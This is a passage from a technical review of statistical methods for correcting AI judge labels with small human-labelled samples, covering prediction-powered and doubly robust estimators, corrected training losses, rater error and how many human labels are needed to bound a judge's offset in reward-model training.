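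Even with known sampling probabilities, the developer must decide how many labels to give each group. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, using answers by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 8,000 multiple-choice questions. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence, drew 200 to check against the answer key, and repeated the draw 5,000 times. The typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when they drew equally from each group and 2.46 when they drew in proportion to group size. A simple random sample would give about 2.8, so equal allocation was worse than not grouping. Most answers had similar confidence, so equal allocation used many of the labels on small groups.

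The best possible allocation gives more labels to larger groups and to groups in which correctness varies more. It reduced the error only slightly further, to 2.41 points, and requires information that a developer lacks beforehand. The model's stated confidence was often wrong, but this didn't bias the estimates because the confidence was used only to form the groups. A judge's score could be used in the same way.

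### Correcting an average without modelling the judge

A random subsample lets a developer correct an average of the judge's labels without assuming anything about the judge's errors. In its basic form, prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes the average amount by which the judge's labels exceed the human labels in the subsample and subtracts it from the judge's overall average. The judge may favour long answers or err more on tax questions, but a random subsample contains these errors, on average, in the same proportions as the full set.

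Suppose a judge calls 60% of 10,000 answers good. In a random subsample of 200, the judge calls 64% good and people call 53% good. The estimated share of all 10,000 that people would call good is 60 − (64 − 53) = 49%.

A tuned version starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust for an unrepresentative draw:

estimate = human average in subsample + λ × (judge's average elsewhere − judge's average in subsample).

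The judge called more of the subsample good than of the other answers, so the subsample was probably a little better than the whole. The weight λ depends on how well the judge's labels predict the human ones. A λ of 0 ignores the judge, and a λ of 1 gives the basic method. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and half of the answers are good, the best λ is about 0.625. Taking the judge's average elsewhere as 60%, the estimate is then 53 + 0.625 × (60 − 64) = 50.5%.

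Landesberg and Narayan used the doubly robust form, which adds the average leftover error in the subsample to the average calibrated label. Here 75% of the answers that this judge labels good are good, as are 12.5% of those it labels bad. The average prediction is 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 12.5 = 50%, the average leftover error is 0.5 points, and the estimate is again 50.5%. The form is called doubly robust because, with a large sample, the estimate is correct if either the predictions or the selection probabilities are correct. A developer who draws the subsample knows the selection probabilities, so wrong predictions only make the estimate less precise.

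*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each method. The table applies these formulas to two judges, assuming that half the answers are good and judge labels are unlimited. A variance of 100% means the judge adds nothing to the human labels.

| Method | Sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7 | Sensitivity 0.6, specificity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
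| Human labels alone | 100% | 100% |
| Basic prediction-powered | 76% | 160% |
| Tuned or doubly robust | 62.5% | 96% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 167% | 2,400% |

The tuned and doubly robust methods are equally precise for yes/no labels in large samples. Their precision can differ for scores, because the tuned method's single λ captures only a straight-line relationship between judge and human scores, whereas the doubly robust method's predictions can follow a curve.

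Chen and colleagues tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, in three pairings of Claude Opus 4 with another language model. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, and the subsample was a random 10% of the votes. Over 1,000 random draws, 90% intervals for the win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with the tuned and doubly robust methods, 0.35 to 0.44 with the basic one, and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen. In some pairings, the uncorrected judge's intervals never contained the true win rate.

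The comparison did not include an estimate from human labels alone. Each subsample had 41 to 49 votes, which by the usual formula would give an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. The judges' J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, so even the best methods had little to gain from the judges' labels. The test shows that tuning limits the harm a weak judge can do, but it does not show that using such a judge reduces the number of human labels needed.

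### The corrected anchor loss

Correcting an average isn't enough for a reward model, which needs the right label for each kind of answer. We can apply the same idea to the training loss. Let ℓ(r, y) be the anchor loss for an answer with reward r and label y. The corrected loss is

average of ℓ(r, a) over all answers + average of [ℓ(r, h) − ℓ(r, a)] over the subsample.

For any reward model fixed before the subsample is drawn, the judge-label loss in the subsample equals the judge-label loss over all answers, on average over random draws. The two terms therefore cancel on average, leaving the average of ℓ(r, h) over all answers, which is the loss the developer would have computed if people had labelled everything. If selection probabilities are unequal, each bracketed term is weighted by 1/(Nπ) before summing, where N is the number of answers and π is that answer's selection probability.

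If people have labelled a random 1% of the answers, replacing the judge's labels with theirs removes only 1% of the judge's average error. *Doubly Robust Self-Training* (2023) fixes this by giving each of the n human-labelled answers a weight of 1/n in the correction instead of 1/N, where N is the total number of answers. It proves that, under certain conditions, the true parameters are a local minimum of the corrected loss but not of the ordinary one. *Context-Aware Doubly-Robust Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) writes the same loss as a judge-label loss minus a correction for bias.

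The guarantee has a gap. It covers a reward model chosen before the draw, but training chooses the reward model afterwards, using the subsample. Suppose a network is flexible enough to set each reward separately, and the anchor loss is squared error. The best reward for a human-labelled answer is then

r = a + (N/n) × (h − a).

Suppose a judge scores 100,000 answers, each 1 point too high, and people label 1,000 of them. An answer that the judge scores 5 and people score 4 gets a reward of 5 − (100,000/1,000) × (5 − 4) = −95. The other 99,000 answers keep the judge's scores, which are still 1 point too high. The average reward is exactly right, but every individual reward is wrong. The problem is worse with yes/no labels and the logistic loss, because if people reject an answer that the judge accepted, the loss keeps falling as the reward goes to minus infinity.

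Real networks share weights between answers, so they won't go that far, and they may learn a pattern such as leniency toward tax questions more easily than 1,000 separate exceptions. But large networks can memorise training data. Multiplying both judge-label terms by a λ below 1, while leaving the human-label term unscaled, limits the damage without changing the average loss over random draws. With λ = 0.5, the same answer gets a reward of about 3 instead of −95. Calibrating the judge's scores first also helps, because it shrinks the differences that the correction multiplies. The developer should keep some human labels out of training and stop training when the loss on those labels starts to rise.

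### Tests of corrected losses in training

Xia and colleagues used a corrected loss for direct preference optimisation and tested it on writing text with a given sentiment, summarising, and answering single questions. The corrected loss did better than simply mixing human and AI labels, and nearly as well as training on human labels for the whole dataset.

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, argue that removing all of the bias can be a mistake. A correction that does so is only as precise as the human subsample allows, however many judge labels there are. Their method applies a fraction A of the correction and leaves 1 − A of the judge's bias. With unlimited judge labels, the fraction that minimises the expected squared error is

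A = B²/(B² + S/n),

where B is the judge's bias, S is the variance in the human labels that the judge's labels don't explain, and n is the number of human labels. B and S describe the training gradient, but the formula also works for a simple average score. Take S = 1 and n = 100. If B is 0.5, A is 0.96 and only 0.02 of the bias remains. If B is 0.05, A is 0.2 and 0.04 remains, but the typical error falls from 0.10 to about 0.045.

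The developer has to estimate the bias from the same scarce labels. With 100 labels, the estimate of a true bias of 0.05 could easily be zero or 0.2. Opposite errors on two topics can also cancel, leaving a small average bias. The method is therefore better suited to a developer who wants good average performance than to one who must keep the error below a stated limit.

Frankel and colleagues report better results than earlier methods in reward model training, direct preference optimisation and group-relative training. Their largest experiments used Llama 3.2 3B. One of these used GPT-4 preferences from UltraFeedback, so it tests how well the method recovers one set of labels from another more than how well it recovers human opinion.

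These tests are encouraging, but they cover comparisons and correct answers rather than anchor labels, so they don't show whether a correction puts the zero point in the right place. The HelpSteer2 experiment proposed earlier could test this by including the corrected loss, with human ratings for, say, 5% of the answers.

### Deciding what to label along the way

Developers often use the labels they already have to decide what to label next. This uses people's time well but can invalidate the usual estimators. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated a ranking site with ten language models. A reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, stood in for the human voters, and an average of several judges served as the judge. After a start-up phase, the site chose a pair at random 10% of the time and otherwise compared two of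 the five models that seemed best so far.

Sargent and colleagues built 90% intervals for the difference in score between every two models. With the tuned prediction-powered method, the worst-performing interval contained the true difference 0% of the time. Dividing each correction by the pair's known probability of selection raised this to 88%. Without that weighting, the pairs that the site compared most often had too much influence, which shifted the scores because the Bradley–Terry model didn't fit the votes perfectly. The weighted method also had a squared error 36% lower than that of weighted human votes alone.

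They also prove that some random sampling has to continue. If the chance of asking people about a pair shrinks to zero, no estimator of its win rate can be stable and still improve at the usual rate as data accumulate, even with a judge's help. In a separate simulation, a perfect judge let the site cut its costs by 52.6% by choosing cheaper comparisons, at similar precision. A mediocre judge saved 14.3% and a useless one 0.2%.

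When selecting answers for anchor labels, a developer could favour those with uncertain judge scores while giving every answer at least a 1% chance of selection. If each label is weighted by the inverse of its selection probability, no weight will exceed 100. The developer has to record these probabilities when drawing the sample, because reconstructing them later may be impossible.

Choi and colleagues describe a simpler design with two stages. People first label a small pilot sample in each group, and the developer then sends more labels to the groups where the pilot results varied most. Simply pooling the two stages causes bias. Suppose a group is 80% good. If all ten pilot answers happen to be good, the group looks uniform and gets few further labels, so the lucky pilot keeps a large weight. An unlucky pilot looks more varied, gets more follow-up and loses influence. The pooled average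 is therefore too high. The unbiased estimate counts the pilot answers only as themselves and uses the second stage to estimate the rest:

share good = [good answers in pilot + (N − m) × share good in second stage]/N,

where N is the size of the group and m the size of the pilot.

### Keeping the judge's probabilities

A judge gives the label "good" whether it is 95% or 60% sure that an answer is good. Wang and Li tested whether keeping the probabilities improves a correction. Three language models classified news sentences, online comments and reports of protests, and gave a probability for each category. Wang and Li then used either the probabilities or the most likely category to estimate how the categories varied between sources, places and years.

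The probabilities gave a smaller error than the plain labels in all nine combinations of model and dataset when a human-labelled subsample was used, but in only five without one. With the subsample, using probabilities reduced the error by 3.4% to 20.8% when the correction used the model's output directly, and by 0.6% to 4.1% when a regression first predicted the human labels from that output. The gain with the regression is probably smaller because the regression already recovers some of what the plain labels lose.

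The judge's probabilities help because they make the differences between judge and human labels vary less. Suppose half of the answers that a judge calls good have a 60% chance of being good and the other half have a 95% chance. If the judge reports these chances accurately, subtracting the probability instead of 1 from each human label reduces the variance of the differences by 18%.

On the online comments, direct correction was less accurate than human labels alone in five of six cases, as the variance formulas predict for a weak judge. The regression version beat human labels alone in all nine combinations. Wang and Li studied categories of text rather than the quality of answers, but storing a judge's probabilities is easy, and a developer can't recover them from the labels later.

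### When the human labels are wrong

All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. In practice, each label often comes from one hurried person, while "truly good" means the verdict raters would reach after settling their disagreements. Choi and colleagues show that raters' mistakes bias the estimated share of good answers, just as a judge's do. If raters pass 10% of bad answers and reject 5% of good ones, the estimate is 2.5 percentage points too high when half of the answers are good, and 7 points too high when 20% are.

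Collecting more labels of the same kind does not reduce this error. Random mistakes don't cancel out either when the labels are yes or no. If 90% of answers are good and raters flip 10% of their labels at random, they will label 82% of the answers good. With scores, random errors do cancel out in an average if they are as often too high as too low.

To correct for the raters' errors, the developer needs to know their error rates. Estimating these requires a smaller set of answers with more reliable verdicts, for example from experts who discuss each case, because one label per answer isn't enough by itself. The Rogan–Gladen formula then works for the raters as it does for AI judges.

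Human mistakes also distort estimates of the judge's error rates. Choi and colleagues show how to correct for this if human and judge errors are independent given the true label. That assumption could fail if, for example, a confident tone led both to the same wrong label. The subsample would then make the judge look more accurate than it is.

### Working with few or no human labels

Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, replace the human subsample with three or more imperfect labellers, which can all be language models. The idea rests on how often they agree. If labellers A and B make independent mistakes once the true label is fixed, the covariance of their yes/no labels is

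cov(A, B) = θ(1 − θ) × J_A × J_B.

With a third labeller C, there are three such covariances, and

cov(A, B) × cov(A, C)/cov(B, C) = θ(1 − θ) × J_A².

Three yes/no labellers are enough to solve for all the unknowns. They can produce eight patterns of labels, whose shares sum to one, so the data give seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: θ, three sensitivities and three specificities. If every labeller does better than chance, there is one solution. Two labellers would give only three independent numbers for five unknowns.

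The estimate of J depends on the labellers making independent mistakes. Suppose half of the answers are good and each labeller has a J of 0.6, so each covariance should be 0.09. If shared mistakes raise all three covariances to 0.13, the formula overestimates J as 0.72. This is a serious concern because the judges in *CulturalRiddles* shared about two-thirds of their errors. Egami and Shin weaken the assumption by requiring independence only among texts with similar features, such as length, difficulty and embeddings. They recommend using models from different families and varying the prompts, and offer a test that can detect some violations when there are more than three labellers. Their method also performed well in a validation study where independence held only approximately.

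Anchor labels pose a further problem because the method recovers whatever hidden category best explains the labellers' agreement. If three language models all give high ratings to a style that people dislike, that category may reflect the models' standard of quality instead of people's, and only human labels can show the difference.

Another approach assumes limits on the judge's error rates instead of exact values. Egami and Shin describe work by Chen, Rambachan and Tamer that does this for several labellers and allows any amount of shared error. For example, suppose a single judge calls 60% of answers good, and the developer is confident that its sensitivity is between 0.85 and 0.95 and its specificity between 0.65 and 0.75. If those limits hold for the answers in question, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a true share between 42% and 58%.

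*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses a small human-labelled subsample to set limits on the judge's two error rates. It estimates these rates and the share of bad answers together, using the human labels and a much larger set of judge labels, but keeps each error rate inside a 75% interval calculated from the human labels. This stops the estimates from drifting to implausible values when labels are scarce. The intervals are so narrow that both contain their true rates only about 56% of the time, but Shen and colleagues accept the resulting bias in return for less variance. The squared error was up to about 9% lower than with comparable methods. When they set separate limits for different levels of judge confidence, it was up to about 30% lower than with the best alternative. The gains were largest with the fewest human labels. Limits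 borrowed from an earlier audit have the same weakness as any external subsample, because the judge may err more on the new answers than on the old ones.

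## How many human labels are needed to bound the transferred error

Human labels on a random subsample let a developer estimate, within sampling error, how far the judge's labels are from people's on average. The number of labels needed depends on which error the reward has to avoid. That error may be the judge's overall offset (how much too high or too low it scores all answers on average), its offset in each of several groups, or the difference between two groups' offsets.

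### From a margin to a number of labels

Suppose that people and a judge both score answers from 1 to 5, and that the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of s. In a random sample of n answers, the average difference falls within a margin m of the true offset 95% of the time if

n = (1.96 × s/m)².

With s = 1 and m = 0.1, n is 385. The developer can then subtract the estimated offset from every judge label and be 95% confident that the remaining offset is below 0.1.

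Estimating a difference between two groups takes more labels because both groups' estimates contain sampling error. Each group needs 2 × (1.96 × s/m)² labels, or 769. With ten groups, if each estimate has a 5% chance of missing by more than the margin, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Reducing each group's chance to 0.5% keeps the overall chance below 5%, but raises the 1.96 in the formula to 2.81.

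| Error to keep within 0.1 | Labels per group | Total labels |
|---|---|---|
| One overall offset | – | 385 |
| Difference between two groups | 769 | 1,538 |
| Ten group offsets, all at once | 788 | 7,880 |

Halving the margin quadruples each of these numbers. They hardly depend on the size of the full dataset, so a rule such as "label 5% of the answers" gives different margins for datasets of different sizes. The margin is 0.28 with 50 labels from 1,000 answers and 0.03 with 5,000 labels from 100,000 answers.

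These figures assume the developer corrects the judge. Showing that an uncorrected judge is accurate enough is harder, because the whole confidence interval has to lie within ±0.1. If the measured offset is 0.05, the interval can extend at most 0.05 on either side of it, which takes 1,537 labels.

The formula also assumes that the differences are independent, but answers to the same prompt share some error. Suppose this shared error accounts for half of the variance in the differences. A developer who labels four answers per prompt then needs 964 labels across 241 prompts to estimate the overall offset, compared with 385 labels at one answer per prompt. Having several people score the same answer is inefficient for a similar reason. If inconsistency among raters causes half of the variance, using two raters per answer reduces the number of answers to 289 but raises the number of labels to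 578.

### How much of the label error reaches the reward

A prompt-level offset in the anchor labels passes into the reward in full, so keeping the reward error within 0.1 requires keeping the label error within 0.1. Human comparisons reduce errors that differ between answers to the same prompt. In the earlier example with squared losses, only 20% of the judge's error in the gap between two answers remains. The developer can then accept an error of 0.5 in the labeled gap between long and short answers and still keep the error in the reward gap within 0.1. Checking this takes about 31 human labels in each group instead of 769. The reduction doesn't apply to the difference between cooking and tax questions, because no comparison links them.

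A bound covers only the groups that the developer has checked. If the overall offset is below 0.1, a group that makes up 5% of the answers could still be off by almost 2 points, even if the other answers have no error. Checking ten topics separately can still miss such a group within each topic. If the judge overrates answers with tables by 1 point, and these make up 5% of the answers on every topic, they add only 0.05 to each topic's offset, but the reward model can learn to favour tables.

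*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) makes a related point about rewards that are weighted sums of features. The error in such a reward depends on how the judge's discrepancies line up with the features, and the choice of pairs to label changes how much weight each discrepancy gets. A small average discrepancy is therefore not enough to show that the fitted reward is close to the human one.

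### How far judge ratings can reduce the human sample

Judge ratings are cheap, so a developer may hope to replace some human labels with them. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many when the goal is to estimate an average human rating. The design has two stages: the judge rates all N answers, and people rate a random n of them. Kim combines the two with the doubly robust estimator. Let n* be the number of human ratings that would give the desired precision without a judge, and let R² be the share of the variance in human ratings that the judge's ratings predict. Kim's variance formula then rearranges to

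n = N(1 − R²)/(N/n* − R²).

With n* = 200, R² = 0.70 and N = 2,000 judge ratings, the developer needs 65 human ratings. If the developer can collect 100 human ratings, Kim notes that 400 judge ratings are enough (the formula gives 93 human ratings for N = 400). As N grows, the required number of human ratings, n, falls toward a floor of n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here.

The first formula also gives this floor, with s now the standard deviation of what the judge's ratings leave unexplained. Using a more predictive judge lowers s, but collecting more ratings from the same judge does not.

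If the developer plans with too high an R², they will collect too few human ratings. For example, if they collect 65 human ratings, aiming for the precision of 200, but the true R² is 0.40, the result is only as precise as 106 human ratings alone. Kim recommends planning with a cautiously low value or trying a range of values, since a small pilot can easily overestimate R².

Kim also considers two equal groups of 500 answers, with an R² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The smallest design that matches 200 human ratings uses 33 in the first group and 61 in the second, for a total of 94. A poorly balanced design with 150 and 45 needs 195. Stratifying usually saves less than that contrast suggests, because rating the same share of both groups would take only 102. Compared with equal rates, stratifying saved at most 12.9% of the ratings in Kim's examples, when R² was 0.8 in one group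 and 0.1 in the other. With values of 0.6 and 0.3, it saved barely 2%.

Real judges can be much less predictive than those in these examples. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared judges' scores with workers' ratings in a study of AI and occupations. The ratings had a standard deviation of 1.94, and the best calibrated judge reduced it only to 1.85. For a margin of 0.1, that would lower the number of human labels needed from 1,446 to 1,315 at best. Adding judge predictions to a small human sample made the estimates no more precise in the median case, and the confidence intervals were wider at every sample size tested. Calibration did reduce the average bias to 0.003 or less, but a constant that ignored the judge did about as well, so a small average bias after calibration is not evidence that the judge can tell good answers from bad ones.

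### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when labels are yes/no and the judge is no more accurate than the language model it evaluates, even unlimited judge labels can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

The best unbiased method multiplies the value of each human label by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² is at most 0.5, and the multiplier therefore at most 2, when the judge agrees with the human labels at least half of the time but no more often than the evaluated model's answers are good. The result assumes that people label a uniformly random sample and that the developer wants an unbiased estimate of the average.

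The saving is often smaller than the limit. Suppose that 80% of a model's answers are good and the judge agrees with people 80% of the time. If the judge's only mistakes are rejecting good answers, ρ² is 0.375 and the judge saves 37.5% of the human labels. If it is equally accurate on good and bad answers, ρ² is about 0.26 and it saves about 26%.

A judge can agree with people most of the time even if its labels contain no information about which answers are good. If 95% of answers are good and the judge passes a random 95% of all answers, it agrees with people 90.5% of the time and has no offset.

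Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers. With judges from 2024, including GPT-4, the largest possible multiplier stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using Llama 3.1 405B's probabilities instead of its yes/no verdicts raised the multiplier, to slightly above 2 for a model 5% less accurate than the judge.

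A judge that is more accurate than the evaluated model can exceed the limit. If it makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, it can reduce the human sample by a factor of up to 2/ε, so a judge that makes half as many mistakes could reduce the sample by at most three-quarters. Such a judge may be realistic for tasks in which checking an answer is easier than writing one. With stratified sampling, the conditions for the limit can also fail in some groups, but in the experiments judges rarely cut the number of human labels needed by more than half there either.

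The number of human labels needed depends on the correction method as well as the judge. To estimate a share of good answers to within 5 percentage points when half are good, a developer needs 385 human labels without a judge. With a judge that has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the developer needs 241 using the tuned prediction-powered method but 641 using the Rogan–Gladen correction. The same margin in percentage points can also allow very different errors in the reward. Overstating 50% as 55% adds 0.20 to the log-odds, while overstating 90% as 95% adds 0.75.

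Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have collected enough human data to estimate a judge's bias could just as well use the human data alone. They often could if they only needed an average. But a reward model needs labels on many individual answers, and 385 human scores are far too few to train on. The judge contributes to an anchored reward mainly by labeling answers that humans haven't scored, even when it does little to reduce the number of human scores needed to correct it.

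### When to trust the judges' ranking

Another way to use fewer human labels is to assume that people's preferences follow a pattern already found in the judges' preferences. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) does this to rank language models, combining many judge comparisons with a few human ones. It estimates and removes each judge's tendency to favour whichever answer comes first, then looks for the structure that the judges' remaining preferences share.

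The simplest version takes the judges' consensus scores and uses the human comparisons to estimate one number, which stretches or shrinks them. This is much easier than estimating a separate score for every model, but it fails if people's ranking differs from the consensus. Cai and colleagues work out when the shortcut pays. Their theorem uses four quantities:

- N is the number of models to rank.
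- n is the number of human comparisons.
- d is the number of values that the human comparisons must determine once the judges have supplied the structure. It is 1 for the consensus version.
- Δ is the error that remains when scores with that structure fit human preferences as well as they can. It is the average extra log loss per human comparison.

In large samples, using human comparisons alone gives an expected extra loss of about (N − 1)/(2n). Relying on the judges' structure gives about Δ + d/(2n). The second is smaller only while

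n × Δ < (N − 1 − d)/2.

For 20 models, d = 1 and Δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is 9, so the two methods have equal expected loss at 900 human comparisons. A Δ of 0.01 is roughly the loss from predicting a 57% win rate for pairs that people split evenly. With 200 comparisons, the expected loss is 0.0125 with the judges and 0.0475 without them. With 3,000 comparisons, the losses are 0.0102 and 0.0032, because more human data can't remove Δ while the structure stays fixed.

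The developer doesn't know Δ in advance, so DIAL also has an adaptive version. It fits the judge and human data together and chooses the weight on the judge data by estimating how well the fit at each weight would predict a held-out human comparison.

Cai and colleagues tested both versions on Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM, using more than 410,000 judgements from 21 judges. On Chatbot Arena, both versions agreed well with a held-out human ranking even with few human comparisons. Using human data alone, it took 800 comparisons to get finite scores in every trial. With only 2,000 judge comparisons, extra human data hardly improved the fixed version but kept improving the adaptive one. A rival method that calibrates the judges' consensus against a human ranking came within 0.013 of the adaptive version on a rank correlation, and did measurably better with 3,200 human comparisons.

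DIAL can't bound an offset in anchor labels, because it works only with comparisons.

The trade-off does apply to group offsets, though. Suppose the true offsets of ten groups have a standard deviation of 0.2 around their average and s is 1. Until each group has about 22 labels, subtracting one shared offset gives a smaller squared error than estimating ten separate ones. Sharing is therefore sensible for a very small sample, but it can't keep every group's error within 0.1 because the differences between groups remain.

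### What a few dozen labels can do

Several studies from 2026 recommend or test samples much smaller than 385. Most have a different aim, such as detecting a large effect or improving average accuracy.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) introduces evalstats, a software package for small evaluations. The package doesn't report corrected statistics when a condition has fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo advises aiming for at least 30. The benefit of adding a judge follows the same relationship as in Kim's formula. In simulations, adding a judge whose scores had a squared correlation of 0.4 with human scores was about as useful as having 1.5 times as many human labels, but the judge helped little when the squared correlation was below 0.2.

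The same simulations show why agreement can't replace a correction. On rating scales, tests that used uncorrected judge scores produced the most false findings when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call almost perfect. This happens because a consistent judge with a small bias makes a false difference look precise.

In one example with partly artificial data, a student compares two versions of a feedback tool on 60 practice interviews. The plainer version is really better by 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge is biased towards long answers, and its scores show almost no difference (−0.08 points). The judge's agreement with human scores is 0.83. Correcting its scores with 15 human labels per version gives an estimate of 1.43 points, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 2.32. This correction reveals the improvement without anyone having to suspect a length bias, but the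 interval is still almost two points wide.

For a judge with s = 1 on the five-point scale, 30 labels give a margin of about 0.37. That is enough to detect a judge that scores a full point too high, but not to bound the offset within 0.1.

*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) recommends collecting at least 500 pairs of human and model responses and estimating bias separately for each condition. It also sensibly advises planning for the largest bias that the confidence interval allows. But 500 pairs spread over ten groups leave only 50 per group, which gives a joint margin of 0.40 when s = 1.

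Small samples also limit how complex a correction can be. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compared two ways to combine up to seven judges. One estimates the human label separately for every pattern of verdicts, and the other uses simpler rules, such as a weighted average. Seven yes/no judges can produce 128 patterns, so many patterns have few human labels or none. The simpler rules had a lower average error in 16 of 20 combinations of dataset and sample size, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. In an artificial test where the right answer depended on six judges' verdicts together, the separate estimates did better, but only once the labels covered the patterns. Their error fell from 0.224 to 0.061 as the share of unseen patterns fell from 77% to zero.

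A developer who corrects for every combination of length, style and topic faces the same problem. The developer also needs human labels to choose between corrections. Zhu, Xie and Rao suggest using a quarter of the labels to choose which judges to consider, half to fit the candidate corrections, and a quarter to pick the best correction.

If the developer already knows which bias to remove, a smaller number of examples may still help. *VoirDire* (2026) used between 4 and 64 calibration pairs to make a panel of judges less sensitive to two biases that the experimenters injected, beauty and authority. More pairs reduced the sensitivity further, and with 32 pairs the method was less sensitive than all its rivals. The test measured how far scores moved when the bias was present, so it doesn't show that the resulting scores were at the right level.

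Carefully choosing which answers people label can also save labels, but only for some purposes. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh et al., 2026) estimates how well a judge agrees with people. It draws 20 random subsets and sends people the one in which the judge's agreement with other models is closest to its agreement with them across the full set. This reduced the labels needed by 32.5% compared with using one random subset. The method targets statistics such as rank correlation, and a subset ideal for those may not represent the judge's offset.

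### A guarantee without human labels

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) gives a formal bound that uses no human labels. The method changes something that should not affect the scores, such as formatting, and measures the typical (root-mean-square) change in the scores, D. It then shrinks the scores toward a central value and adds random noise. This guarantees that such a change moves the final scores by more than τ with probability at most δ.

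For τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the proof requires D to be below τ√(δ/2), or 0.035, after shrinking. The proof sets only an upper limit on the noise, so it is mostly the shrinking that brings D below this threshold. In tests with four judges, the adjusted scores had a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings.

This guarantee bounds a judge's inconsistency, not its distance from human opinion. A judge that rates every answer exactly 1 point too high, whatever the formatting, has a D of zero and passes. The guarantee holds only for the set of answers tested and for biases no larger than those measured, and Feuer and colleagues make no claim about accuracy. The shrinking is also a problem for anchor labels because it moves the scores closer together while keeping the answers in order, so a pass mark of 4 no longer sets the same standard.

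### Setting up a check

The margin should depend on the decision the reward is used for. In the earlier example, with human scores averaging 3 and a pass mark of 4, 15.9% of the answers pass when the rewards are correct. If every reward is 0.1 too high, 18.4% pass, and if every reward is 0.5 too high, 30.9% pass. A developer who can accept the first error but not the second might choose a margin of 0.1. If the developer adds up rewards over ten-turn conversations and wants the total to be within 0.5, the margin for each turn is 0.05, and bounding the overall offset takes 1,537 labels. Choosing the best of several answers to one prompt doesn't require bounding the offset, because it is the same for every answer and cancels when they are compared.

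A pilot of fifty random answers, each from a different prompt, is enough for a rough estimate of s. If the pilot gives s = 1, the true value could plausibly be 1.2, so it is safer to plan for 1.2, which raises the sample needed for one offset from 385 to 554.

The developer should name the groups before looking at the labels. Length, formatting, topic and the model that wrote the answer are obvious candidates, because audits have tied judge errors to all of them. Groups may need different numbers of labels. With ten groups and a joint margin of 0.1, a maths group with s = 0.6 needs 284 and an essay group with s = 1.4 needs 1,545. A rare group needs its own random sample, since a group that makes up 1% of the answers would get only about four of 385 labels. If the total is too expensive, the developer can use fewer groups or a wider margin. Widening the margin to 0.2 reduces the 7,880 labels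 for ten groups to 1,970.

Looking through the labels may reveal a group that nobody had named, such as answers with tables. A search through many possible groups will turn up some large differences by chance, so the developer should confirm the finding with new labels.

Bounding the error in the labels does not bound the error in the reward, because the reward model may learn a correction only partly or not at all. The developer can estimate the reward's error by keeping some human-scored answers out of training and comparing their rewards with the human scores. If both are on the same scale, the same formulas apply, with s now the standard deviation of the difference between reward and human score.

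When the language model's answers change, the check needs a new random sample. A smaller sample can show whether a full one is worthwhile. With s = 1, about 88 labels give an 80% chance of detecting an offset of 0.3, which is within the 50 to 200 fresh labels that Landesberg and Narayan suggest for each new system. A sample of this size is still likely to miss a smaller offset, so a developer who needs the 0.1 margin throughout training needs a full new sample each time. For five checks to hold jointly at 95%, estimating one overall offset takes 664 labels per check, or 3,320 in all.
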